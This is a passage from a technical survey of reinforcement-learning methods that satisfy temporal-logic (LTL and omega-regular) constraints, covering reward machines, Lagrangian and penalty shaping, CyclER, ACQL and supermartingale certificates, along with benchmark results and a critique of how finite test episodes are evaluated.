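Kazemi and colleagues extend the construction to an agent that should also earn as much average reward as possible from another source, choosing among the policies most likely to satisfy the rule. The agent can again earn more by postponing what the rule requires, as in Voloshin and colleagues' component with a short and a long loop. For example, if a robot earns 1 for each step it waits in the hall and nothing during a two-step trip to the charger and back after every k waits, its average reward is k/(k + 2), which increases with k.

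Their reward machine uses an extra bit to send the agent to the charger from time to time:

1. While the bit is 0, the agent earns the external reward. At each step the bit changes to 1 with a small probability β.
2. While the bit is 1, a penalty makes every step worse than the worst external reward. The agent can end the penalty by making an accepting move, which sets the bit back to 0.
3. The agent can also reset the automaton or the bit, at a large cost.

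If β is small enough and the penalty for resetting is large enough for that β, the policies with the best average satisfy the rule with maximum probability and come within ε of the best external average. These policies need only finite memory, but the thresholds for β and the penalty again depend on the unknown environment.

Kazemi and colleagues reach the exact optimum by letting β shrink to 0 as the learned policy runs, which requires infinite memory. Their theorem requires only that β tend to 0, but β must also shrink slowly enough for the interruptions to continue forever. They do so with probability 1 if β = 1/(i + 1) at step i, but almost surely stop if β = 1/(i + 1)², after which the robot may never recharge again.

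### Results on the benchmarks

Kazemi and colleagues compared their average-reward method with two discounted ones, Hahn and colleagues' ζ construction and Bozkurt and colleagues' two discount factors. In the first comparison, no method could restart. For each method and benchmark, they drew 200 random combinations of settings and trained for 10 million steps with each combination. On many benchmarks, the discounted methods produced policies with a satisfaction probability of 0 under every combination. On every benchmark, the average-reward method reached probability 1 with at least one combination, but other combinations failed.

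In the second comparison, the discounted methods could restart and the average-reward method still could not. The experimenters tuned all settings by hand for speed and used a model checker to confirm that the learned policies were optimal. These are the training times in seconds for five of the ten benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Product states | Average reward | ζ construction | Two discount factors |
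|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

Across the ten benchmarks, the average-reward method was fastest on three and tied on one, but slowest on the two largest products. Its total time was 41 seconds, close to the 45 and 43 seconds of the other methods, so its advantage is that it works without restarts rather than that it is faster. The reset penalty was −1 on eight benchmarks, −2 on doublegrid and −150 on adverse. In an unknown environment, a user could not use a model checker to find out that −1 was too weak.

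In seven tests with an external reward, all the learned policies satisfied the rule with probability 1. Six had average rewards within about 0.004 of the optimum, and the seventh was 0.1 below it. In a two-state test like the waiting robot, the reported average was 0.999. Keeping β fixed at its default of 0.05 would give only about 0.91, so the 0.999 presumably comes from the version in which β shrinks.

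### Keeping the rule while learning

An agent that knows more about its environment can also follow the rule while it is learning. *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin, 2018) assumes that the agent knows which transitions are possible and a positive lower bound on their probabilities. The agent has to learn the probabilities and the rewards, and it maximizes the mean payoff, or long-run average reward. The rule is a parity condition, which can express any omega-regular property. Each state has a number, and the lowest number that recurs forever must be even.

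A rule can be satisfied almost surely, meaning with probability 1, or surely, meaning on every possible run. Almost-sure satisfaction is easier to achieve. Suppose action a, repeated forever, visits the required state infinitely often with probability 1, while action b may give more reward but never leads there. The agent tries each action n times. If b seems to give more reward, the agent then repeats a cycle of K times b and once a; otherwise it repeats a forever. This strategy needs only finite memory. A large enough n makes a wrong estimate unlikely, and a large K keeps the reward lost by taking a small. An unlucky sample can reduce the agent's reward, but the agent still satisfies the rule almost surely because it takes a infinitely often in both cases.

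Sure satisfaction takes more care. Suppose the rule is GFr → GFc ("if r recurs forever, so does c"). The robot can run errands, which earn a high reward and end at r or c with equal probability, or it can rest, which earns no reward and never breaks the rule. Always running errands satisfies the rule with probability 1, but not surely, because every errand could end at r.

To exclude that run, the robot needs a limit on consecutive misses, after which it rests forever. A fixed limit does not work, because the robot will eventually reach it with probability 1 and earn nothing more. The robot can instead set the limit at 8 misses before its first visit to c, 9 before its second, 10 before its third and so on. The probability that it ever reaches the limit is then at most 1/256 + 1/512 + … = 1/128. On every run it either visits c infinitely often or eventually rests forever, and with probability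 above 99% it earns the full average reward. This policy requires infinite memory because the limit grows without bound.

Křetínský and colleagues apply this kind of monitoring to ever longer episodes of exploration and optimization. In an MDP that is a single end component, for any ε and δ above 0, they prove the following:

| Rule | Average reward | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | Within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ | Finite |
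| None | Best, with probability 1 | Infinite |
| Holds with probability 1 | Within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ | Finite |
| Holds on every run | Within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ | Infinite |

In the last row, "the best" means the best that any policy satisfying the rule on every run can approach. The agent can attain that optimum exactly, still with probability 1 − δ, if the lowest number in the whole component is even, because it can then keep exploring everywhere without endangering the rule. Otherwise it may have to commit to one region. Suppose a state numbered 1 separates two regions in which the rule can hold, and no state has a lower number. The agent can cross that state only finitely often, so it must eventually settle in one region based on the data it has. Křetínský and colleagues prove that no strategy can then guarantee a near-optimal average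 with probability 1, or the exact optimum with high probability.

The agent knows a lower bound on the transition probabilities, so it can calculate in advance how long to explore, which neither of the other two methods allows. The bound for random exploration is exponential in the number of states. Under the sure constraint, the agent first discards every state from which it cannot guarantee that it will satisfy the rule. For the robot, this includes the loading bay, since the ramp may lead to the zone and the stairs may lead to the store room. In an MDP with several maximal end components, the guarantee covers the average reward within the component where the run ends up, which may be a poor one.

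## Policy optimization with neural networks, and checking the result

Most of the learners described so far store a separate estimate for every state and action, which is impossible for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. Deep reinforcement learning instead represents the policy with a neural network and adjusts the network's weights after each batch of experience to increase the expected return. A liveness constraint affects this training only if it changes the return or restricts the actions.

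### Adding the constraint to the reward

A Lagrangian turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one by adding the constraint to the objective with a weight λ. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, do this with eventual discounting. Let R(π) be the expected discounted reward of a policy π, and V(π) its eventual-discounting value before normalization. If the discount factor at accepting states is 0.99, a policy that is certain to satisfy the formula has V(π) = 100. Training maximizes

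R(π) + λ · V(π).

The goal is the highest R among the policies with the highest possible V. Shah and colleagues prove that a finite λ achieves this if there is a gap ε > 0, meaning that every policy below the maximum V is below it by more than ε. Such a policy loses more than λε in the second term. If each reward lies between r_min and r_max, the first term can make up for at most (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ). It is therefore enough that

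λ > (r_max − r_min) / (ε(1 − γ)).

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a gap of 1 requires λ above 100, and a gap of 0.01 requires λ above 10,000.

A user cannot check the gap, because it depends on the unknown transition probabilities and on every policy that the network can represent. The gap is always positive for a finite set of policies, but a network's weights vary continuously. For example, across policies in which a robot takes the shortcut ever more rarely, V approaches the maximum without reaching it, so the gap is 0. A finite λ may still work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In practice, Shah and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune, for example by raising it until the policy visits accepting states often enough.

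Even with a positive gap, there may be no optimal policy. In the earlier example with the actions "stay" and "go", every stationary policy that sometimes goes has V = 100, and the policy that always stays has V = 0. The gap is 100, so any λ above 0.1 is large enough. But the agent still earns more by going less often, so training pushes it towards a policy that, in any test of fixed length, looks as if it never goes.

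### Rewarding progress around a cycle

V changes only when the agent visits an accepting state, which may take a long and precise sequence of actions. One of Shah and colleagues' test environments, FlatWorld, is a plane with colored regions. The agent must visit red, green and yellow forever and never enter blue:

G(Fr ∧ Fg ∧ Fy) ∧ G¬b

The agent also earns a reward for visiting small purple regions. An untrained agent comes across these regions long before it completes a tour of the other three colors, so it learns to collect the purple reward and ignores the formula.

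Cycle experience replay (CyclER) also rewards partial tours. The automaton for this formula can check the colors in a fixed order, since all three must recur forever. It starts in state 1, moves to state 2 at red, to state 3 at green, and to the accepting state 0 at yellow. It can skip states if several colors occur at once. Before training, a search through the automaton lists every route from the start to an accepting state and from one accepting state to the next, leaving out detours.

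Suppose an episode ends after the agent has visited red and then green. It has not reached the accepting state, so its unshaped reward is 0. CyclER gives each move along a route of n moves a credit of 1/n:

| Route | Labels required | Credit for this episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 0 | red, green and yellow together | 0 |
| 1 → 2 → 0 | red, then green and yellow together | 1/2 |
| 1 → 2 → 3 → 0 | red, then green, then yellow | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 |

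At each accepting visit, and at the end of the episode, the algorithm uses the steps since the last accepting visit to find the route with the highest total, and assigns the credit for that route. The designer therefore doesn't need to know which routes are possible. Here the regions do not overlap, so only the last route is possible.

The agent receives credit for each move only once between visits to accepting states. Otherwise it could collect credit forever by repeating a loop that shares some moves with a good route but never reaches an accepting state. The policy's input includes a record of the moves already credited.

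A complete tour earns 1, the same as an accepting visit without shaping, so a failing run can gain at most 1 extra, from its last, unfinished tour. The guarantee of eventual discounting therefore carries over almost unchanged. It still requires a bound M, valid for all policies, on how late failing runs make their last accepting visit. No such M exists if there is no limit to how rarely the agent can take a fatal risk. With M = 100, the discount factor at accepting states must be at least 0.9995 for the score to be within 0.05 of the satisfaction probability.

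For formulas with few automaton moves, CyclER can also reward the agent for getting closer to the next label. This requires a robustness measure, a number for each label that measures how near the agent is to making it true, such as the distance to a region. Without one, CyclER's reward for a formula like FGx is the same as the unshaped reward.

Shah and colleagues trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Their other two environments used simulated robots, which had to keep visiting four colored zones in one and keep pressing two buttons while avoiding moving obstacles in the other. The table gives the average number of accepting visits per episode, with the average task reward in parentheses. "Unshaped" is the 2023 method of Voloshin and colleagues, which gives reward only for accepting visits.

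| Training reward | FlatWorld | Zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER and task reward | 2.0 (45.3) | 1.8 (−27.8) | 2.6 (30.4) |
| Unshaped and task reward | 0.0 (103.4) | 0.0 (−3.8) | 0.0 (118.8) |
| Unshaped only | 0.8 (30.8) | 0.0 (−2.7) | 0.6 (13.2) |

With the unshaped reward, the agents collected more task reward but never completed a tour. Removing the task reward helped only a little, so competition between the two rewards was not the only problem. Two older schemes that compute rewards from robustness measures also produced no accepting visits in Zones or Buttons.

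In FlatWorld, a CyclER policy trained without the task reward made 2.2 accepting visits and collected a reward of 27.4 from purple regions. The policy trained on both rewards made 2.0 visits and collected 45.3. The choice of λ mattered more. The agent averaged no accepting visits at λ = 100 and λ = 200, 2.0 at 300, and 2.1 at 400. The task reward fell from 69.6 at λ = 200 to 37.2 at 300 and 34.3 at 400.

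### A penalty for never succeeding

Zeitler and colleagues require the constraint to hold with probability 1. To turn this into an ordinary reward problem, they change the environment as follows:

1. Add a step counter to the state.
2. After a certain step, each accepting visit sends the run, with a small probability ξ, into a "success" copy of the environment. The copy has the same transitions and rewards.
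3. At a later step m, apply a large penalty if the run has not reached the success copy.

The proof considers only policies that use the counter for the first k steps and then act on the environment's state alone. If such a policy can violate the constraint, with at least some probability u it gets trapped early in a component without accepting states and later incurs the penalty. A policy that satisfies the constraint has at least some probability v of reaching the success copy in every block of n steps, where n is the number of states. After ℓ blocks, its probability of incurring the penalty is at most (1 − v)^ℓ.

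The designer first makes the penalty large enough to outweigh any reward a violating policy could earn, then makes m large enough that satisfying policies almost never incur the penalty. Suppose the highest possible return is 10 and u = v = 0.01. The penalty must then be worth about 1,005 at the start of the run. For satisfying policies to lose at most 0.05 on average, m must allow for nearly 1,000 blocks. Both u and v depend on the transition probabilities, so a learner cannot calculate the required penalty or m.

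Without the restriction on the counter, an agent could make accepting visits only until it reached the success copy, because after that it could no longer incur the penalty.

Zeitler and colleagues tested a version of this on simulated aircraft that follow a leader. At each step, the agent chooses between a safe controller and an experimental one, and earns a reward of 1 for choosing the experimental one. In the recurrence task, two aircraft must both keep returning to a small region behind the leader, but entering it together breaks the separation rule. Once both have visited, the episode ends in success with a fixed probability; otherwise, both must visit again.

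They compared shaped PPO with soft actor-critic (SAC) and constrained policy optimization (CPO). They trained SAC, which reuses old experience and encourages random behavior, on the same shaped reward. CPO does not change the reward and is designed to keep an expected cost below a limit at every update. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, with the percentage of the maximum reward in parentheses. In the single-aircraft tasks, the aircraft has to reach a target region only once.

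| Method | One aircraft | One aircraft, obstacles | Two aircraft, recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, penalty for safety only | 2 (78.4) | 20 (94.3) | 0 (99.2) |
| Shaped PPO | 100 (53.1) | 100 (89.2) | 100 (59.4) |
| Shaped SAC | 100 (48.7) | 100 (92.8) | 0 (100) |
| CPO | 100 (40.5) | 0 (24.3) | 12 (22.6) |

In the two-aircraft task, CPO learned to send both aircraft into the region, which sometimes succeeded and otherwise broke the separation rule. The comparison was uneven. CPO trained for about 2 million steps and the other methods for about 8 million, although CPO had stopped improving on two of the three tasks. Its cost was 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, with a limit of 1. If an episode incurs this cost only once, the limit allows a violation in every episode.

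Zeitler and colleagues report that SAC never sent the aircraft towards the region, and suggest that it stopped exploring too early. This is hard to reconcile with SAC's reward of 100%, which means it used the experimental controller at every step. That controller steers both aircraft to the center of the region, so the failure seems more likely to have been a collision there.

The penalty in these tests was also smaller than the proof requires. With γ = 0.995 and episodes of 400 steps, it was about −1,485 on the last step, or −200 when discounted to the first step. Its discounted size equals the highest return that an endless run could earn, so a policy that always violates the constraint never benefits from doing so. But a policy that violates the constraint in 10% of episodes loses only 20 on average, which extra reward can offset.

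A large penalty can also outweigh the reward. In another test, a satellite had to reach a target orbit with as little thrust as possible. Training produced a policy that reached the orbit with and without an obstacle in the way, but some other policies did not. The best policies used 57% more energy than the theoretical optimum without an obstacle and 37% more with one.

### Separate estimates for safety and goals

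*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) treats the safety and liveness parts of a formula differently. Its method, ACQL, covers the recurrence class, the formulas that a deterministic Büchi automaton can express. That class includes G¬b ∧ GFc but not FGy.

For each automaton state, the method separates the outgoing moves that lead to a dead end, from which the automaton can't reach an accepting state, from those that don't. The first group gives the safety condition and the second gives the subgoals. The only dead end in the robot's automaton is *trap*, so while the automaton is in *away*, the safety condition is ¬b and the subgoal is the charger. Both can change when the automaton state changes, so a region can be forbidden during only one stage of a task.

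Because the agent's input includes the current subgoals, it can learn from failed attempts through hindsight experience replay. If the agent heads for the charger but ends up by the stairs, the algorithm also stores the attempt as a successful trip to the stairs.

For safety, a second network estimates the lowest safety margin the agent will ever reach after an action. The margin is positive while the safety condition holds and negative when it fails. The agent chooses the action with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated lowest margin is above 0. An ordinary cost constraint would instead require estimating the discounted sum of future costs and choosing a suitable limit for it.

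The constraint applies to the expected lowest margin, so it does not guarantee safety when outcomes are random. If the lowest margin is 0.5 on 90% of runs and −0.5 on the rest, the average is 0.4, and the policy meets the constraint even though it is unsafe on one run in ten.

Manganaris and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to their optimal values in finite MDPs, provided that the safety estimates change fastest, the reward estimates more slowly and the discount factor for safety slowest. However, the reward is 1 for each step in an accepting state, with ordinary discounting, so a policy that risks failure but visits these states more often may be optimal.

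ACQL was tested on five tasks with a simulated point mass, quadcopter and four-legged robot, using 5 million training steps and five training runs per task. In the only recurrence task, the robots had to travel between two goals forever while avoiding an obstacle. ACQL succeeded in 62.5%, 82.5% and 77.5% of test episodes, respectively. Two earlier methods, one based on reward machines and the other on separately trained skills, never succeeded. On the other four tasks, ACQL's success rates ranged from 60% to 100%. The 60% result had a standard deviation of 54.8 points, which is exactly what three perfect runs and two complete failures would produce.

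Success depended heavily on both main components. Across the tasks other than the loop, removing hindsight replay reduced the success rate from 91.5% to 12.9%. On the tasks with safety constraints, replacing the lowest margin with a discounted sum of costs reduced the success rate from 75.4% to 4.6%. Manganaris and colleagues also ran a trained policy on a real robot arm in a storage cabinet, though the task was only to visit three places once.

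### What a test episode measures

No finite episode can show that a policy satisfies a recurrence formula, so none of these scores directly measures whether a policy does so. For the loop task, Manganaris and colleagues count a 1,000-step episode as a success if the agent stays safe and completes at least one loop. The average rewards of 0.9 to 2.4 suggest that the agent rarely completed more than a few loops.

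Shah and colleagues count accepting visits, but even two visits in each of 50 episodes would be weak evidence that an agent will keep making them forever. An agent with a 3% chance of getting stuck forever before each visit would produce this record about 5% of the time, even though its satisfaction probability is 0. In one of their tests, an agent trained with the unshaped reward completed a tour of FlatWorld, which would have counted as a success if the test had ended at the accepting visit, but it then turned around and made no clear progress towards a second tour.

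A policy's randomness can also make eventual failure certain. Shah and colleagues' policies draw each movement from a normal distribution, which gives every possible movement some probability. If the agent can always reach the blue region within some fixed number of steps, it will eventually enter that region with probability 1, however many tours it completes first. Always using the mean of the distribution would avoid this, but the tests did not use that policy.

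In Zeitler and colleagues' aircraft tests, the network's input includes the elapsed time throughout the episode, because a constraint with a deadline depends on the time. But their proof allows the policy to use the elapsed time only for the first k steps, and nothing in the training enforces this limit. A network could learn to share the region for 400 steps and then do something else, and its success rate would still be 100%. Zeitler and colleagues also selected each algorithm's best policy by its success rate, which tends to make the reported rates too high.

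Finite tests can also make a policy look worse than it is. A policy that returns to the charger every 2,000 steps satisfies GFc, but a 1,000-step episode may not include a single return.

For a finite environment with a known transition table, a model checker can determine whether the learned policy satisfies the constraint, as in the experiments of Hahn and colleagues and of Kazemi and colleagues. Continuous environments have infinitely many states to check.

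### Certificates for a trained policy

A supermartingale certificate can prove that a fixed policy satisfies a recurrence condition with probability 1 even if there are infinitely many states. (A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value.) Let T be the set of accepting product states. The certificate consists of a set I of product states, a function W on I and a number ε > 0 that meet three conditions:

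1. The run starts in I and, under the policy, stays there with probability 1.
2. W is never negative.
3. From every state s in I outside T, the expected value of W after one step is at most W(s) − ε.

Since W starts at W(s), falls by at least ε per step on average and cannot go below 0, the expected time to reach T is at most W(s)/ε. W can rise by any finite amount when the agent leaves T. The agent is still in I, so the same argument applies again, and the agent returns to T infinitely often with probability 1.

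Suppose the robot starts in the hall. At each step there, it drives to the charger with probability 0.01 and otherwise waits. From the charger, it always returns to the hall on the next step. Let I contain (hall, *away*) and (charger, *home*), with W = 100 in the hall and W = 0 at the charger. From the hall, the expected next value is 0.99 · 100 = 99, so the conditions hold with ε = 1. If the robot always waits, the expected next value is still 100, so the check fails.

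The certificate also covers the safety half of the rule. If the robot ever takes the shortcut, the set I must include the states with *trap*. None of these states is accepting and the robot can never leave them, so W would have to fall by ε per step forever, which is impossible because W is never negative.

Certificates of this kind also exist for other omega-regular properties, but finding a suitable W usually requires constrained optimization, which scales poorly. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, show that reinforcement learning can supply one. Give the agent a reward of 1 at every state in T, discount every step by γ, and let V be the value function of the fixed policy. Then

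W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(s)

is a certificate, provided that the policy returns to T with probability 1 and the expected time to reach T has an upper bound H that holds throughout I.

There is no reward outside T, so V(s) = γ · E[V(s′)] there, where s′ is the next state. V therefore rises on average by a factor of 1/γ per step as the agent approaches its next reward, and W falls by as much as V rises. This decrease is at least (1 − γ) · γᴴ⁻¹, which serves as ε.

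This reward can lead a learner to the wrong policy because it favors frequent visits over guaranteed ones. That is not a problem here because the policy is already fixed, and V is only used to check whether the agent keeps getting closer to its next visit.

For rules that are not recurrence conditions, this reward requires knowing which sets of states the policy never leaves. Abate and colleagues therefore add a second design that needs only the specification and combines eventual discounting with penalties. The ratio of its rewards to its penalties again depends on a bound like H.

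Both designs were tested on a grid of 400 cells where moves sometimes slip sideways. The test used two policies for each of eight formulas, one that satisfies the formula with probability 1 and one that does not, and computed their value functions exactly. All the satisfying policies passed the check and all the others failed. A model checker found that the failing policies had satisfaction probabilities between 0.02 and 0.83.

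The method has not yet been tried with neural networks, and precision is likely to be a problem. If the agent takes 1,000 steps to reach T and γ = 0.99, W may fall by only about 0.0000004 per step while its value is close to 100. With γ = 0.999, the fall is about 0.0004, but W is then in the hundreds. If the errors in an estimate of W are larger than the fall per step, the check can fail even if the policy is correct. A check that passes is valid however W was found, so an engineer could also train a network to meet the three conditions directly. According to Abate and colleagues, such learning methods exist for reachability and stability, but not yet for omega-regular properties in general.

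A policy that satisfies the rule with probability 0.9, like the robot's best policy from the loading bay, cannot have a certificate of this form. Other certificates give lower bounds on the probability instead.

The first condition is the hardest to establish from data, because the run must stay in I with probability exactly 1. A rare transition out of I may never appear in a sample, so checking the certificate requires knowing which transitions the environment allows.
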